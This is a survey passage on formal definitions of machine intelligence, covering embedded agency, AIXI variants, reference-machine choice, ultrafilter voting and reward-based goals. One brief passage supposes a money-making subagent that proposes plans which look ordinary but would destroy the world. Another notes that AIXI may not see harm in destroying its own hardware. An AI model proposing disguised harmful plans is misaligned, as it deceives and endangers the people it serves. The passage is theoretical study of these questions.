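Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate a clean line between agent and environment with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and may come across copies of herself. She is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she acts in, so the world can change or destroy her.

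AIXI is like Alexei. Its hypotheses about the environment are all programs, and no program can calculate AIXI's own actions. A complete description of a world containing AIXI would have to include those actions, so none of AIXI's hypotheses can be such a description. A world that contains a second AIXI has the same problem. The theorem that AIXI's predictions become accurate assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, it doesn't apply in such a world.

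Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that even if the world is not computable, AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable method. If another method has a 300-bit program, its total advantage over AIXI can never exceed about 300 bits, however many predictions they make. But the results about how well AIXI acts rely on the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

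AIXI may also see no harm in destroying its own hardware. It plans the best action after every possible future percept, including percepts that arrive after something has crushed its processor. Suppose it could earn a reward by selling the processor for scrap. Some of its hypotheses predict that it will receive the reward and then carry on as before, while others predict that rewards will stop. Both kinds fit its whole experience equally well, because all of that experience comes from times when the processor was working. AIXI might come to favour the second kind if damage to a cable had once blanked its camera. It could therefore learn some caution from near misses, but nothing in its design identifies the processor as the source of its choices. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent that does not recognise that outside forces can alter its hardware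 or memory may behave very riskily.

Putting the agent in the world also makes it harder to say what choosing means. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill. The program has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the 5 pays more, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Surprisingly, it takes the 5 if it searches for long enough.

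If the program found a proof of the statement "If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing", it would take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program would not have taken the 10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the program eventually finds it.

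Alexei doesn't have this problem because his button presses come from outside the game, so he can consider what each would do without contradicting any fact about the game. Demski and Garrabrant survey what a theory of embedded agents would need, but don't propose a replacement for Υ. The needs they cover include a way to compare actions, models of the world that fit inside the agent, and ways to build trustworthy successors and keep an agent's own parts from working against it.

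### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring propose a replacement, which they build in stages. They first combine universal intelligence with Russell's bounded optimality, so that at each step an agent chooses both an action and its own next program, within fixed limits on time and memory. They then change the second choice to a proposal, and the environment determines which program the agent actually has. Finally, they remove the separate computer, so that the environment carries out the agent's calculations. This makes a time limit unnecessary, because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do.

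One can write the resulting measure as

V(π₁) = the expected sum of γ_t u(π₁π₂...π_t), over every later step t

Here π₁ is a string of at most l bits that a designer places in the world, rather than a policy. A probability rule ρ describes how the world behaves, and π_t is whatever that part of the world has become by step t. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight of step t. Actions and percepts no longer appear. The most intelligent agent is the starting string with the highest V.

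Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its heart. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart. The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. If we count every step equally, a starting pattern whose heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step scores 9 on average, and one with a 99% chance scores 99. The agent might have to learn to dodge the moving patterns or build a shield to reach the higher score.

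Two programs that would always choose the same actions can now have different scores, because the environment can respond to their code as well as their actions. An enormous look-up table, for example, would do badly if it did not fit in the available space. Orseau and Ring also point out that for every agent there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it no reward, but gives every other agent full reward. So no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

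The measure still requires someone to supply ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the universe to do so. It also draws a sharp boundary between agent and environment only at the first step. After that, the heart might drift away from its original cells, or the agent might spread until nobody could say which cells belonged to it. Orseau and Ring treat what an agent is, and what it means for one to die, as questions their framework lets people ask. Demski and Garrabrant object that the measure relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who stands outside the world and picks the best string to put into it. An embedded agent is inside the world, so it can't work out how to think from that position.

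Orseau and Ring avoid the puzzles of self-reference by scoring every possible string and taking the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. This does not help someone who has to write the program. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent could put off an important task forever, because each version could leave the task to the next, trusting that it would get done.

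### Predicting one's own actions

A less drastic change is to keep actions and percepts but have the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole history, including the agent's actions. The agent predicts the next percept from the history and the action it is considering, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

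An action now counts as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and a machine pays out whichever button it presses. Under the second, the agent presses left 10% of the time, and the machine never pays. AIXI would give either button a 50% chance of a payout. Joint AIXI reasons that pressing left would make the first hypothesis 90% likely, so it presses left, even though its choice of button doesn't affect the payout. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which means choosing the action that would be the best news. The alternative, causal decision theory, considers only what an action causes.

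Many researchers had assumed that Joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They showed that for some sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. AIXI does not have this problem because it gives the rule some weight from the start, and the rule is never wrong. Joint AIXI also judges its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so some action sequences can favour hypotheses that are wrong about the rewards.

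Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI behaves badly in practice, because no program can produce the troublesome sequence and Joint AIXI might never choose those actions. They found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to exactly 1, the agent learns any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions. Environments with chance remain an open problem. The equivalent of Υ would be a policy's expected reward when the percepts follow Joint AIXI's predictions, though Wyeth and Hutter do not propose a new measure of intelligence.

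*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea further. It defines a "universe" as a single rule, written λ, that gives the joint probability of all actions and percepts. The agent assigns probabilities to many universes, giving simpler ones more weight, and updates these probabilities after each percept and each of its own actions. Its best policy again maximises expected reward, using the agent's mixture of universes to calculate the probabilities of percepts.

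The main addition is a set of hypotheses large enough to include the agent itself. These hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle or a similar device. A reflective oracle is an imaginary source of answers about programs that use the same oracle. Such questions can lead to contradictions, because a program could consult the oracle about whether it will print 1 and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is consistent. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier agent that relies on such an oracle, partly because an algorithm can approximate it, but they consider its assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

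An agent whose beliefs are about universes can also reason about agents like itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while if only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or betray, whatever it does itself, expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from betraying. An agent that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from betraying. The preference for simple universes favors this second kind of belief. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, the description of their universe needs to include it only once, which makes it roughly 1,000 bits shorter than the description of a universe with two unrelated programs of that length.

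If the other player really is a twin, agents that reason this way end up with 3 points each instead of 1. But an agent can mistakenly trust a similarity that doesn't exist. It may also believe that departing from its usual behaviour is evidence of living in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs and never discovers the mistake. The theory's ideal agents are uncomputable, and they must all consult the same oracle for their predictions about one another to agree. The theory also leaves out changes to an agent's policy, whether by the agent or by its environment.

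| Measure or theory | What gets the score | Does the best agent predict its own actions? | Can the world alter the agent's program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | A policy | No | No |
| Orseau and Ring | A string of bits in a world | Only if that helps | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | A policy | Yes | No |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | A policy | Yes | No |

Only Orseau and Ring's measure can directly represent what happens when an agent sells its processor for scrap. The theories that predict the agent's own actions are more informative about how to reason from inside the world, but they still assume that the agent stays intact.

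### Teams

The mathematics also lets us treat a team as either several agents or one. If we draw the line around one member and fix the policies of the others, they become part of that member's environment. If we draw it around the whole team, the team's policy takes in everything the members observe and produces everything they do, and their messages to each other become internal.

The team's score does not follow from its members' scores. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. One program can see where it is but cannot open a door, and another can open a door but cannot see the prize. Alone, the first never wins and the second wins half the time. If the first can tell the second which door to open, they always win. Teams can also do worse than their members would alone. If a lone agent checks for a fault 90% of the time, but each of three agents checks only 30% of the time because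 it expects the others to check, the chance that anyone checks falls to 66%.

The members of a team may also want different things. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a second agent to make money for it. If the second agent cares only about money, it might suggest plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more. If we draw the boundary around both agents, we get a single agent whose parts are in conflict.

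*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that AI agents built on the same underlying model could coordinate with very little communication if they recognised how similar they were. Real systems can only approximate the theory's ideal agents, and it is an open question how much of this benefit they would get. Testing one copy alone would not answer that question, so anyone who plans to use a team of agents has good reason to test the whole team as well as its members.

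## Which environments count, and how much

Drawing a boundary around an agent determines which policy is scored, but the score also depends on how much weight each environment gets. If one agent does better in some environments and a rival does better in others, the weights determine which counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Critics have objected to how they measure simplicity, to how much it affects the score, and to using it at all.

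### The argument for simplicity

Legg and Hutter argue that simpler environments should have more weight. Their argument has three premises: infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, intelligent agents use Occam's razor, and a measure of intelligence should reward agents for using it.

The weights cannot all be equal. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that no probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, and the same is true of any infinite list of environments. This alone forces some preference for simplicity. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the weights must approach zero as complexity grows, because otherwise they would add up to infinity. But they need not fall at any particular rate. For example, every environment of up to 1,000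 bits could have the same weight, with the weights falling only after that. The specific weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore depends on the argument about Occam's razor.

Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor applies here. Solomonoff's theory of prediction treats programs as possible explanations of the data and favors shorter ones, whereas a measure of intelligence uses programs as test questions for the agent. He argues that longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. He kept this point in the 2009 conference version of his paper although reviewers discouraged it.

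Legg and Hutter's distinction between complexity and difficulty partly answers this. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They give the example of a complex environment that always gives the full reward. This environment adds the same amount to every agent's score, so its weight doesn't affect the ranking. A simple environment can also set a difficult task, such as earning a reward by drawing against a perfect chess player. The program for that opponent is short because it searches every line to the end, and Legg and Hutter set no limit on an environment's computing time.

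Universal intelligence gives more weight to simple environments, so it rewards agents for expecting the world to have a simple explanation. Giving more weight to easy problems would instead reward agents for expecting their problems to have simple solutions.

### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines can change K only up to a fixed limit, which Legg and Hutter regarded as some protection, though they acknowledged that the switch can change which of two agents ranks higher. A difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the three-environment example, a difference of only three bits swaps the weights and puts the specialist ahead of the generalist.

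Hibbard proved that a suitable machine can give almost all the influence to any chosen environment. To favor chess, for example, we can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces chess. If a program starts with ten 0s, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. All other programs do nothing. This machine can still run every environment, but chess has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. If Deep Blue's value at chess is 0.9, it scores at least 0.45. An agent that earns nothing at chess scores less than 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking, which placed Deep Blue below a simple table learner.

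Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can do similar damage to AIXI, which takes its initial beliefs from the weights. They start with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

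The agent then starts 99% sure that any departure will end its rewards. While it follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change that probability. If it departs, it expects no reward under the first hypothesis and at most 1 under the second, for an average of less than 0.01. It will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a dogmatic prior.

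Suppose an agent receives a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy gets one digit in three right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior would stay with the policy, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. Given a row of slot machines, it could play the same one forever as long as that machine paid out occasionally. An agent that cared only about its next reward would not get stuck in this way, because losing all later rewards would not matter to it.

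The choice of machine does much less harm when an agent only has to predict. Someone who predicts the weather wrongly still sees the weather and can learn from the mistake, whereas an agent that acts may never see what would have happened if it had acted differently. When the agent predicts a deterministic computable sequence, switching machines changes the upper bound on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant.

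Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built with one universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine defines universal intelligence. They also keep AIXI the same and change the measure, giving 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Finally, they conclude that for every computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine gives that policy a score close to the maximum.

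AIXI is therefore guaranteed the top score only if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can free an agent from its starting weights, though it involves dangerous experiments. Exploration improves only the agent, so the ranking of agents by Υ still depends on the machine that defines the measure.

### Looking for a natural machine

These theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that ordinary ones are bad. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. Their suggestion is reasonable but hard to turn into a rule.

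One possible rule is that the chosen machine and some standard machine should each be able to run the other's programs with only a short addition, called a compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated the compilers for their own bad machines. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but it can also be short, because "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The rule also requires someone to choose the standard machine, so the problem of choosing a machine remains.

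Two machines can disagree widely about how agents rank even if the compilers between them are short. If each machine can run the other's programs with at most c extra bits, switching machines can change each environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c in either direction. One agent is certain to stay ahead of another only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times as high. That factor is 4 for one-bit compilers and about a million for ten-bit compilers. Few agents could have such a lead, because even random actions earn some reward in easy environments.

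Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines without starting from a standard one. He considered moving at random from machine to machine, with a higher chance of moving to machines that the current one can simulate with a short program. If there were a stable set of probabilities for being at each machine, the most probable machines could reasonably be called natural, but Müller found that no such set exists.

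Legg and Joel Veness suggested symmetric weights in 2013. We can give every environment a twin with the same weight, in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. If an agent ignores everything it observes, as a rock, a random agent or a program that prints digits does, its scores in the two twins add up to 1, so its overall score is one half. With these weights, an agent that does nothing can come close to the highest score only if every agent scores close to one half. This is the most useful of the restrictions, but it doesn't determine how agents that respond to what they observe rank against each other. A machine could still give most of the weight to chess and its twin, in which losing is rewarded.

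Legg and Hutter were therefore wrong to describe their measure as free of subjective criteria. Two researchers who agree on a machine can still use Υ to compare agents, but their choice of machine is a judgement, and a third researcher could reasonably choose another.

### The influence of very simple environments

Simple environments may count for too much even on an ordinary machine. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

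The figure of 100 bits is best taken as an illustration. A single 101-bit environment has a weight of about 4 × 10^−31, but there may be an enormous number of such environments, so their combined weight can be far larger. The figure also depends on the machine. If every program had to start with 101 idle bits, all environments would be above 100 bits, but every weight would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of agents would stay the same. Hibbard points out that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score.

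He adds that luck in these environments can outweigh skill elsewhere. Suppose a 10-bit environment gives its full reward to any agent whose first action is "left". An agent that happens to go left gains 1/1,024, about as much as it could gain by performing perfectly in a million 30-bit environments. A similar environment will reward going right, but the two cancel out only if the machine gives them the same weight.

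Some environments are simple to describe but still difficult, such as one containing a perfect chess player, so a high score reflects more than success at trivial tasks. A stronger objection is that the score gives little weight to some environments that matter in practice. A hospital or a law court would take a very long program to describe, so an agent's ability to work in one hardly affects its score.

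### Environments as voters

Alexander proposes comparing agents without weighting environments, by treating each environment as a voter that supports whichever agent earns more reward there. An ordinary majority vote can produce a cycle. If one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, any rule that avoids such cycles and meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter.

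An ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs, that is, sets of voters large enough to decide an election. It has to meet four conditions:

- The empty set does not win.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common form a winning bloc.
- For every set of voters, either that set wins or the remaining voters do.

These conditions prevent circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning bloc of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and those shared environments also form a winning bloc.

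Alexander is mainly interested in free ultrafilters, in which no single environment is a winning bloc. He proves that in any environment without randomness, a program that ignores its observations and replays an agent's actions earns the same total reward as the agent. If one environment decided every comparison, such a program could therefore match any agent.

Alexander's comparison uses a free ultrafilter, so no finite set of environments can win the vote. If each environment appears once in the list of voters, all those below a trillion bits together have no influence on the result. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, depends almost entirely on a finite set of environments. Alexander's comparison is hardly an improvement, because any real agent will meet only finitely many environments.

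Alexander's approach has the advantage of allowing general theorems. For example, suppose a team follows its first member if the first observation is an even number and its second member if it is odd. Alexander proves that if each member is more intelligent than its counterpart in a rival team, the whole team is also more intelligent than its rival. An example with two equally weighted environments shows that a weighted sum does not guarantee this.

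| Agent | Even environment | Odd environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A's rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B's rival | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A if even, B if odd | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A's rival if even, B's rival if odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The theorem rules out the case where A and B each beat their rivals easily but lose as a team. The reason is unattractive, because either the even environments or the odd ones decide the result and the others make no difference. If the even ones decide it, an agent that is perfect in them and useless in all the odd ones ties with an agent that is perfect everywhere.

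The comparison also ignores the size of the margin, so an agent gains as much from an extra 0.00001 of reward as from an extra 10,000. Alexander defends this by arguing that one could multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without really changing it. A more serious practical problem is that nobody can give a concrete example of a free ultrafilter, which mathematicians have proved along with the fact that free ultrafilters exist. Alexander accepts that his method can't be used for actual calculations. The result also depends on which ultrafilter and which list of environments one chooses, and that choice is at least as arbitrary as the choice of a reference machine.

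### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem, unlike their measure, gives every problem the same weight.

Hibbard studied a measure of intelligence that gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of internal states. Each environment has finitely many states and never returns to the same one during a test. He proved that under this measure every agent gets the same score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

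The proof pairs environments. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns to that state. Each possible reward therefore occurs equally often at every step, whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent presses the left button and receives a reward. Half of the environments that fit this experience will reward pressing left the next time and half will not, so the agent has learned nothing useful.

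Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the seemingly artificial condition that states never repeat, because by the second law of thermodynamics some irreversible process is always taking place somewhere. Intelligence is useless in his model because environments are weighted equally, so the past carries no information about the future. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

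This partly supports Legg and Hutter, because simpler environments generally have more patterns to learn. But it does not show that their weights are the only suitable ones, and not every reference machine avoids the problem. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which all agents get the same score if only the first m rewards count. Each program on this machine starts with m bits that determine which of the agent's first m actions to reverse. Every pattern of reversals is equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference.

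Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few tiny environments from dominating. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so complex ones can weigh as much as simple ones or more. He would also use numbers for actions and observations, because people often predict by noticing that a situation is close to one they have met before, and numbers make closeness easy to define. These choices are sensible, but he makes them to bring the environments closer to the physical world, which makes the measure less universal.

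### Whether simpler worlds are more likely

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in very different ways, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, since elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies, and organic molecules into cells, plants and mammals.

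The charge of vagueness does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The galaxies are not a good counterexample either, because K measures the length of the rule that produces a world, not the number of things in it, and a short rule can produce a lot of intricate structure.

A better objection is that we have no reason to expect simplicity. Dominitz and Manski cite a recent defence of Occam's razor by Tom Sterkenburg, who argues from machine learning theory that preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to learn, without assuming that the truth is simple. His argument might justify an agent in using the razor, but not weights that make the razor succeed. If the weights favoured environments where the simplest explanation usually failed, agents that avoided the razor would score higher, and the formula alone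 gives no reason to call those weights wrong.

Dominitz and Manski describe two ways to judge a decision without assigning probabilities to environments. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst-case result. Minimax regret looks at how far each option could fall short of the best available one and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the three-environment example, the generalist's values were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the specialist's were 0, 0 and 1. The generalist wins by maximin, because its worst value is 0.2 and the specialist's is 0. They tie by minimax regret, because each falls short of the other by at most 0.8.

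Neither rule can rank agents over all computable environments. One environment gives no reward to any agent, so every agent's worst value is 0. For any agent, there is also an environment that gives full reward only for a long sequence of actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's regret can come arbitrarily close to 1. Someone must therefore exclude unrealistic environments before applying either rule. Dominitz and Manski base their own view on this step, suggesting that intelligence might be the general ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, without assuming too much or ignoring credible information. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic".

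### Weighting by what agents meet

If the aim is realism, one can weight environments by how likely an agent is to meet them. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, based a measure on this idea, which he called pragmatic general intelligence. He wanted it to fit people and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but also specialised for particular environments and goals. In a slightly simplified form, which leaves out how long the agent has for each goal, the measure is

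Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g), summed over every environment μ and goal g

Here ν(μ) is the probability of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the probability of having goal g in that environment, and V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent is expected to achieve that goal there. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes the measure as an agent's expected performance on goals drawn from γ in environments drawn from ν. If ν(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)) and the only goal is to collect the environment's reward, Π becomes Legg and Hutter's Υ.

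Suppose a household robot has a value of 0.8 in kitchens and 0 at board games, while a games program has 0 in kitchens and 1 at board games. If kitchens have a probability of 0.9 and board games 0.1, the robot scores 0.72 and the program 0.10. With the probabilities reversed, the robot scores 0.08 and the program 0.90. The examiner who tests agents in fifty kitchens and the one who tests them on fifty board games can therefore use this formula and still disagree, a problem that Legg and Hutter's fixed weights were meant to solve.

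Only the form of Π is universal. Anyone can choose ν and γ, but two scores are comparable only if they use the same ones. Scoring each agent on the environments it normally meets would be a mistake, because a thermostat would then score almost perfectly. A system could also get a high Π from a single very common environment, so Goertzel adds a separate measure of generality to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

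The advantage over Υ is that the weights can be checked against evidence. Goertzel describes how to estimate his measures by observing a real system in a real environment. Two people who disagree about how often household robots encounter stairs can count, but they could not settle which reference machine is correct by observation. Records of what agents have encountered so far are a poor guide to new situations, though, and handling the unfamiliar is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give environments that no agent has encountered yet. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel had already suggested a compromise, the embodied communication prior. It defines general intelligence for agents that have bodies and interact with each other, and he hoped it would be neither too mathematically general nor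 too closely tied to human beings.

Goertzel also proposed an "efficient" version of the measure that accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. Schaul and colleagues consider scores of this kind seriously flawed, because an agent can exploit them by acting very fast and at random. An agent that earns a reward of 0.01 in a thousandth of a second has a rate of 10 per second, while a careful agent that takes a second to earn 0.9 has a rate of 0.9.

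*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that Legg and Hutter's formula also assumes that different environments can be meaningfully compared and combined into a single number. The other weighted measures share this assumption. A value of 0.8 in a kitchen equals a value of 0.8 at chess only because of how someone scaled the rewards. Halving all the rewards in the kitchen would have the same effect on the total as halving the kitchen's weight. People who agreed on how often an agent would meet each environment could therefore still disagree about the agent's score if they disagreed about how much a well-cooked meal is worth compared with a won game.

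## Goals and reward

In the formula for Υ, the rewards that each environment sends determine what the agent should achieve, including how much something like a well-cooked meal is worth. Legg and Hutter chose reward partly because an agent that doesn't understand language can't be told its goal in words. They also considered building a particular goal into each agent, but then the agent could be tested only on that goal. Reward avoids this limit because each environment can reward something different.

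The drawback is that an agent has to find out what its task is as well as how to do it. Legg and Hutter note that this also makes animal experiments hard to interpret. Suppose two programs are equally good at finding their way through mazes, and each of 100 trials gives a reward of 0.01 for reaching the exit. One program takes 5 trials to discover that reaching the exit is rewarded, and the other takes 50. They score 0.95 and 0.50, although they differ only in how quickly they worked out what the examiner wanted.

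Russell and Subramanian's utility function is external to both the agent and its environment, so it can cover outcomes that the agent never perceives. A designer who wants a dam to last a century can include that goal in the utility function for the robot that builds it, whereas a robot that learned from reward would need its first signal much sooner.

### Ability and willingness

Legg and Hutter exclude agents without aims because nobody could observe such agents' intelligence. This is reasonable for an agent that does nothing, but many agents that ignore reward have aims of their own.

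In Raven's Progressive Matrices, each question shows a short series of shapes and asks which of several others continues it. Suppose a child could solve 90% of the questions but finds them dull and ticks boxes at random. With eight boxes to a question, the child gets about 12.5% right, the same as a child who guesses because they can't solve any. Most people would say that the test had failed to measure the first child's intelligence, and they would know how to check, for example by offering a prize or watching the child play a favourite game.

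A program whose only goal is to collect blue stones creates the same problem for Υ. It might explore, plan and build tools with great skill, but its score would include only the reward it happened to receive along the way. Anyone who watched it for a while could see how capable it was, so Legg and Hutter's reason for leaving out aimless agents doesn't apply to it.

Υ therefore measures ability and willingness together, because it scores policies, and a policy specifies what an agent does, not what it could do. One could try to define ability as the score an agent would get if it wanted reward, but that requires changing the agent's goal while leaving everything else about it the same. This is easy if a program stores its goal in a separate file, but it may be impossible for a child or a trained neural network. Legg and Hutter's practical purpose makes the lack of a separate measure of ability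 easier to accept, since someone who needs a machine for a job needs one both able and willing to do it.

### Agents that seek punishment

An agent can also pursue the opposite of reward. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so that an environment can punish an agent as well as reward it. They give every agent a dual, which acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Every environment also has a dual with the opposite rewards, and the two have the same weight, as in Legg and Veness's symmetric weights.

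To turn any reference machine into one that gives these weights, one can start every program with an extra symbol that determines whether to reverse the signs of the rewards. On the new machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores, so if an agent has a universal intelligence of 0.2, its dual has −0.2. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with weight 1/8 and lasting two rounds. In the first, going left gives a reward of 0.1 in round one and 0.9 in round two, and going right gives −0.1 and −0.9. The second environment is the dual of the first. An agent that seeks reward goes left in round one, then goes left again if it was rewarded and right if it was punished.

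| Agent | Left is rewarded | Right is rewarded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.225 |
| Seeks punishment | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.225 |
| Always goes left | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Alexander and Hutter also consider ignoring the sign of the score, which would rank the agent that seeks punishment as high as the one that seeks reward. They compare the punishment-seeking agent to a person who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right. They regard the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

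Ignoring the sign helps only agents whose goal is the exact opposite of reward. The collector of blue stones still scores 0 if it ignores rewards. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each environment to decide whether to seek reward or punishment throughout also scores 0. Alexander and Hutter use this agent to argue for their symmetry, but it also counts against both measures, because it is as skilful in every environment as an agent that always seeks reward.

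If an owner knew that an agent's score was negative, they could put its skill to use by reversing the signs of its rewards. But it may be impossible to find this out. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric reference machine for which no program can determine, from an agent's code, whether the agent's score is positive or negative. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

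When rewards can be negative, the position of zero also matters. Alexander and Hutter give the example of a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollar, which a player should never leave. If every payout drops by 1 dollar, the player should leave at once. An agent that knew its environment perfectly and could not leave would behave the same way in both cases.

### Whether reward can express every goal

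Universal intelligence can cover goals in general only if reward can express them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if we accept both this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and his colleagues made the related proposal that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward.

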